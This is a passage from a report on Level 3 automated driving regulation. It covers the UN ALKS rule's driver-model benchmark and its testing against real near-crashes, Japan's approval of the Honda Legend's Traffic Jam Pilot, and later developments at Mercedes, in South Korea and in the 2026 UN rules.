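| 1.75 s | Braking reaches full force | 2.7 m | 0.8 s |
| 2.18 s | Both cars travel at 40 km/h | 2.0 m | – |

This collision is avoidable under both methods. With a starting gap of 9.5 metres, the simulated driver would hit the other car at a closing speed of about 10 km/h, but the formula would still require the ALKS car to avoid it.

When the other car drifts across slowly, the two methods disagree in the opposite direction. At 0.5 metres per second and with the original 12-metre gap, the simulated driver is already braking before the tyre reaches the measuring point, and avoids the crash. If the ALKS car had not slowed by then, its time to collision would be 0.6 seconds, which is below the formula's threshold. The formula would therefore not require it to avoid the crash, although the general rule on preventable collisions would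 still apply. On these assumptions, the formula becomes the stricter method above a sideways speed of about 0.8 metres per second, so the European Commission's concern about consistency was justified.

After the formula was adopted, GRVA's seventh session received a proposal to clarify the meaning of "anticipated" time to collision in the cut-in rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The model against 38 real drivers

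Olleja and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and the University of Leeds tested whether the model brakes as a competent driver would. By then the regulation also contained a second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the risk.

The data came from SHRP2, an American project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. The researchers narrowed 685 cut-in events to 38 near-crashes that they could reconstruct from video and radar. In each one, they removed the human driver's braking, held the car at its previous speed and used each model to determine when to brake. The other car always followed its original path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

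The competent and careful driver model crashed in three of the 38 events. It braked in 34 events, later than the human driver in 27 of them, and its median delay across the 34 was half a second. It did not brake in the other four, and none of them ended in a crash. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash but braked earlier than the human driver in 28 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds across all 38. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

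The worked example shows why the competent and careful driver model reacted late. It takes 1.15 seconds to react however fast the other car swerves, and it responds only to that car's position. All three crashes involved relatively high sideways speeds. The human drivers often anticipated the move, and 63 per cent of them braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, whereas the model did so in 35 per cent of its events.

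A benchmark that brakes too late could pass a system that would crash where an attentive person would not, while one that brakes too early could class a crash as preventable when no human could have prevented it. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and testing models against real crashes as well as near-crashes.

The sample limits how far these results apply to ALKS. Every event was a near-crash, so the sample includes no drivers who failed to avoid a collision. The researchers left out events involving distraction, which suits a benchmark for careful drivers, and events in which the driver steered away instead of braking. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and poor video made some distances uncertain. The selection also excluded cut-ins at very low speeds, such as those in traffic jams, even though driving in traffic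 jams was the main use of the original 60 km/h regulation. The study is strong evidence that a fixed reaction time describes human driving poorly, but weaker evidence about how often the benchmark would fail in a slow queue.

### From an equivalent standard to the UN rule

Japan kept the UN groups informed of its own rules while the ALKS text was still in draft. In February 2020, GRVA received a copy of Japan's notice to the World Trade Organization about coming changes to Japanese safety regulations. In March, Japan's representative presented MLIT's *Automated Driving* (2020) to WP.29 and promised that Japan's requirements would be consistent with those under discussion there, and that Japan would apply the UN regulations without delay once they existed.

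The day after the UN vote in June, MLIT described its April standard as equivalent in content to the new regulation. The main requirements match, as Tada's summaries of both texts include a takeover warning, a safe stop, driver monitoring, cybersecurity and a recorder. The comparison with a competent and careful driver appears only in MLIT's account of the UN rule, which also describes a combination of simulation, track tests, road tests and document review. Judging by these summaries, the two texts required equivalent functions, but the UN text set a more specific standard for their performance.

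On 25 December 2020, MLIT amended the national standards to require automated driving devices that keep a car in its lane on motorways to meet Regulation No. 157 itself. The change took effect on 22 January 2021, the day the regulation came into force. According to MLIT, the same amendment extended the cybersecurity and software update rules to cars without automated driving devices. The Honda Legend had received its approval in November 2020, when only the national standard applied.

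## The approval of the Honda Legend and Level 3 cars since

On 11 November 2020, MLIT granted type designation to a version of the Honda Legend, a large hybrid saloon, with a Level 3 system called Traffic Jam Pilot. MLIT described this as the world's first type designation of a car with an automated driving device. The National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory had checked the car against Japan's safety standard of March 2020. The approval came ten weeks before Regulation No. 157 took effect.

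The timing of the approval fit the government's roadmap for automated driving, which aimed to bring Level 3 expressway cars to market by about 2020. On the day of the approval, Honda (2020) announced plans to launch the car by the end of March 2021.

Honda had to meet requirements that an ordinary new model does not face. One of its chief engineers, 九鬼 (2024), described them to a working group of Japan's Digital Agency in *Honda LEGEND の トラフィックジャムパイロット における データ記録（DSSADおよびその他）の概要*. Honda needed a certificate for its cybersecurity management and a separate document in which the minister set the system's operating conditions. Reviewers assessed the system's driving through vehicle tests, simulation and an audit of Honda's development records. Tests on public roads were optional.

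### Why the Legend counts as the first

Audi came closest to being first. In July 2017 it presented the A8, a production saloon designed for Level 3 driving. Its system, also called Traffic Jam Pilot, was meant for motorway queues at up to 60 km/h. Germany had just changed its traffic law to allow such driving, but there was not yet a UN rule under which an authority could approve the technology. No authority approved the A8 for Level 3 driving, and Audi never activated the function in customers' cars. It dropped the function in spring 2020, shortly before WP.29 voted on Regulation No. 157.

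In November 2020, Autonomous Vehicle International reported that no manufacturer had yet put a Level 3 car on general sale. Waymo was already running driverless taxis in Arizona but did not sell them. The Legend's distinction is therefore narrow, as it was the first model that an authority approved for Level 3 driving and that private customers could then obtain.

Toyota launched a rival system, Advanced Drive, in Japan at about the same time, on the Mirai and the Lexus LS, but did not assign it a level. *Stepping Into SAE Level 3* (Visnic, 2021) pointed out that Advanced Drive lacked the feature on which Honda based its Level 3 claim.

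### A drive with Traffic Jam Pilot

The operating conditions that MLIT published limit the system to expressways and connecting roads reserved for motor vehicles. They exclude sharp bends, service areas, toll plazas and stretches with no central divider. The system may not run when heavy rain, snow, dense fog or low sun prevents it from recognising the road or other vehicles. The lane must be congested or nearly so, with vehicles ahead and behind both driving near its centre. The car also needs correct data from its detailed map and from navigation satellites. The driver must wear a seat belt, sit properly and not use the pedals or steering wheel.

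In its press information for the launch, Honda (2021) describes a drive that begins with ordinary driver assistance and moves to Level 3 when traffic slows.

| Situation | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic flows freely | Keeps its speed, distance and lane; a blue light on the steering wheel shows when hands-off driving is possible | May let go of the wheel but must watch the road (Level 2) |
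| Speed falls below about 30 km/h in a queue | Starts Traffic Jam Pilot; blue lights also come on above the navigation screen and on the glovebox | May watch television or a DVD, or search for a destination, on the navigation screen |
| Queue moves at up to about 50 km/h | Follows the vehicle ahead, stops and restarts within the lane | Stays ready to take over |
| Queue clears or the exit approaches | Sounds an alarm, turns the lights orange and displays a message | Must take over |
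| Driver does not respond | Sounds a louder alarm, tugs the seat belt and displays an instruction to drive | Must take over |
| Driver still does not respond | Uses the hazard lights and horn, slows and stops, moving left to the hard shoulder if possible | – |

The system starts below 30 km/h and stays on up to 50 km/h, so it does not hand control back to the driver each time congested traffic briefly speeds up. Both speeds are below the UN rule's original limit of 60 km/h.

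Traffic Jam Pilot starts automatically once hands-off assistance is running and its operating conditions are met. Regulation No. 157 requires the driver to take a deliberate action to start the system, and it is unclear whether switching on the assistance beforehand would have met this requirement. The final stop could include lane changes, which the original UN text did not provide for. Honda warned that the car might stop without changing lanes and said it could not guarantee a safe stop in every situation.

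Honda's advice to drivers was not entirely consistent. In its sales announcement, Honda (2021) promised that they could watch television while the system drove, but in a footnote it asked them to pay constant attention to their surroundings. The footnote covered the whole package of functions. Its advice was correct for most of them, which were Level 2, but contradicted the main benefit of Traffic Jam Pilot. On the dashboard, Honda gave drivers the more practical advice to pay attention to the area around the instruments, where a transition demand would appear.

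### Sensors, backups and records

According to Honda, the car detects its surroundings with two front cameras, five radars and five lidars, which measure distance with laser light. Lidar gives finer detail than radar but is more affected by rain. The car locates itself by combining the sensor readings with satellite positions and a three-dimensional map of the expressway. In *Level 3 Automated Driving System, Traffic Jam Pilot*, Kanou, Horiba and colleagues (2021) say that better sensor fusion, positioning and predictive control made the system possible.

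A near-infrared camera beside the navigation screen monitors the driver. It detects which way the driver is facing, whether their eyes are open and whether they are moving, so that the car can assess whether they could respond to a transition demand.

Because a driver who is watching a film cannot be relied on to brake the moment a part fails, Honda duplicated the brakes, the steering and their power supply. The diagram that 九鬼 presented shows two batteries, and two secondary control units beside the main one. Honda said it had decided on these backups and the emergency stop before MLIT issued its safety guideline in September 2018.

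Two of the control units each keep a record of the system's operation. For every transition demand, emergency manoeuvre or detected collision, they store the cause, the location and the time to the second. The car also records video of its surroundings, at a resolution too low to read number plates, but overwrites it after a certain number of recordings. Investigators could therefore use the records to establish whether the driver or the system was driving, but they might not have video of the crash.

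### What Honda's tests could show

Honda reported simulating about 10 million traffic situations and test-driving about 1.3 million kilometres on Japanese expressways. It used the test-drive results to make the simulations more realistic. According to Honda's *Initiatives in the area of Automated Driving Technology*, the analysis established that the car would not cause a collision under Traffic Jam Pilot. Honda also expected the system to halve injury crashes in expressway congestion, compared with human driving.

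The test distance alone cannot support either conclusion. Even if the system drove all 1.3 million kilometres without causing a collision, its true rate could be as high as one collision every 430,000 kilometres. That is the 95 per cent confidence limit, found by the standard statistical rule of dividing the distance by three. Injury crashes are much rarer than that even with human drivers. Because the system can run only in queues, it was probably in control for a small part of the distance. The carmakers' association estimated that proving safety by mileage alone would take 11 billion miles, almost 14,000 times Honda's total.

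The case therefore depends on the simulations, which can cover rare events a test driver might never meet, such as a late cut-in on a bend in the rain. Their value depends on which situations Honda included and how realistically it modelled other drivers. Honda developed its own verification process because no international one existed. Its public accounts do not include the pass criteria or the number of failures. MLIT's reviewers had better evidence than outsiders have, because they could examine the development records.

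Honda did not publish the calculation behind the expected halving of injury crashes either. It may have assumed that the system would prevent the crashes a Legend driver would otherwise cause, but not those caused by other drivers, such as when a lorry approaches a queue too fast and a stationary car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Neither Honda's launch material nor the presentation by 九鬼 three years later includes crash, recall or usage figures for customers' cars. Such figures would not have settled the question quickly, because each of the 100 cars Honda planned to build would have had to drive 13,000 kilometres under Traffic Jam Pilot to match the test distance. At an average of 20 km/h, that is 650 hours in traffic jams per car.

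### One hundred leased cars

Honda began leasing the Level 3 Legend in Japan on 5 March 2021, six weeks after Regulation No. 157 took effect. It set a reference price of 11 million yen including tax, roughly US$100,000 at the time, but did not sell the car outright. Only selected dealers could lease and service it, because workshops needed special certification to work on automated driving equipment.

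Honda limited production of the Level 3 Legend to 100 cars from the start. It ended the whole Legend line around the end of 2021, as it wound down car assembly at its Sayama plant. The model's short life is therefore poor evidence of how well Traffic Jam Pilot worked or how many people wanted it.

Honda next planned to bring Level 3 to its 0 Series of electric cars. In a 2025 presentation, Honda said it aimed for "eyes-off driving" even on roads the car had never driven. In March 2026, however, Honda cancelled the 0 SUV, the 0 Saloon and the Acura RSX as demand for electric cars fell. Two months later, Honda (2026) confirmed plans to launch its next generation of driver assistance in 2028 and fit it to more than 15 models over five years. Honda (2025) had described that system as assistance that controls acceleration and steering. The driver would remain responsible under that description,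 unlike with Traffic Jam Pilot.

### Mercedes-Benz and the move to "Level 2++"

Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, granted the first approval under Regulation No. 157 in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. Mercedes began selling the system in Germany in May 2022 on the S-Class and the electric EQS, for use at up to 60 km/h. After WP.29 raised the UN limit, Mercedes obtained approval for speeds up to 95 km/h. Carscoops reported that the faster version was available only in Germany, while American cars kept the lower limit.

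In the United States, Mercedes offered Drive Pilot only in California and Nevada. In January 2026, *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech* (McDee, 2026) reported that the company would stop offering it on its newest models, starting with the updated S-Class. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the pause to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes itself cited American regulation and the system's value to customers. A UN approval did not help with American regulation, since the United States does not apply Regulation No. 157 and Mercedes had to deal with each state separately.

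The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is what carmakers call a Level 2++ system. This is a marketing term rather than an SAE level, and it describes systems that handle most of a journey, including city streets, while the driver keeps watching and remains responsible. Such a system can work in far more places than a traffic jam assistant, and the manufacturer does not have to show that the car can drive safely without the driver's attention.

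Japanese carmakers are moving the same way. In August 2026, Toyota announced a Level 2++ system for private cars from 2028 that would allow hands-off driving on ordinary roads (News On Japan, *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028*). *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan* (Ziegler, 2026) describes similar plans across the industry from the 2027 financial year.

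### South Korea's missing Level 3 car

Hyundai Motor Group planned to launch its own Level 3 system, Highway Driving Pilot, on the Genesis G90 in 2022. Kia, which belongs to the group, advertised it for the EV9 in 2023, at speeds of up to 80 km/h. The group postponed both launches. *자율주행차 3대 강국 도약을 위한 자율주행 실증도시 추진방안*, MOLIT's January 2026 plan for a city-wide trial of automated cars, reviews the state of the industry but mentions no Korean Level 3 car on sale, so it is unlikely that either model had been sold with the system by then.

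MOLIT repeated that South Korea had written the world's first Level 3 safety standard, but it judged the country's technology to be behind that of the United States and China. The number of zones for testing automated vehicles had grown from 6 in 2020 to 55 in 2025, while the distance driven in tests had risen less than fourfold. Start-ups did most of the development, and their vehicles still had a person on board, while American and Chinese companies were running commercial driverless taxis.

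MOLIT gave several reasons. Korean developers had relied on rules written by engineers, while leading foreign companies had moved to AI models that learn to drive from large amounts of data. Start-ups could not afford the computing power or car fleets this approach needs. Established carmakers held back because they feared a crash under automated driving would damage trust in their ordinary cars.

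As examples of that caution, MOLIT said that Honda had stopped after 100 Level 3 cars and that BMW had obtained certification in 2024 but had not sold its system. Neither example is strong, because Honda had announced the 100-car limit before delivering the first car, and BMW had announced its system as an option in Germany from March 2024. MOLIT's remark about BMW can therefore at most apply to other markets.

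The review also covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which became available in South Korea in late November 2025 for about 3,000 American-built cars. It is legally Level 2 because the driver is responsible for any crash, but MOLIT rated its technical ability at Level 4 or 5, without offering test results. Still, the comparison shows that a Level 2 car may be able to drive in many more situations than an approved Level 3 car.

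South Korea's plans now focus on Level 4. In November 2025 the government set a target of commercial Level 4 driving by 2027, according to Financial News' *Full-scale Launch of 'Level 4' Self-Driving in 2027* (2025). It also proposed creating a legal entity to take on the driver's duties. For a trial, MOLIT chose the whole city of Gwangju, which has more than 1.3 million people, and planned to divide 200 cars among about three companies. A test driver would start behind the wheel, move to the passenger seat in the second stage and leave the car in the third.

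### The UN regulation of June 2026

WP.29's June 2026 rules cover automated driving systems in general, including those in vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. Manufacturers must run a safety management system throughout the product's life and support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. They must also monitor their vehicles after sale and report how they perform. If this duty had existed in 2021, Honda would have had to report how the Legend performed after sale.

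The new rules still require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). WP.29 also amended about 90 existing regulations, many of which were written on the assumption that every vehicle had a driver. Supporters included Japan, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and the United States.

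S&P Global expected the rules to take effect within a month. That seems too early for any part adopted under the 1958 Agreement, because the treaty allows six months for objections. If a new UN regulation followed the same timetable as Regulation No. 157, it would take effect in about January 2027.
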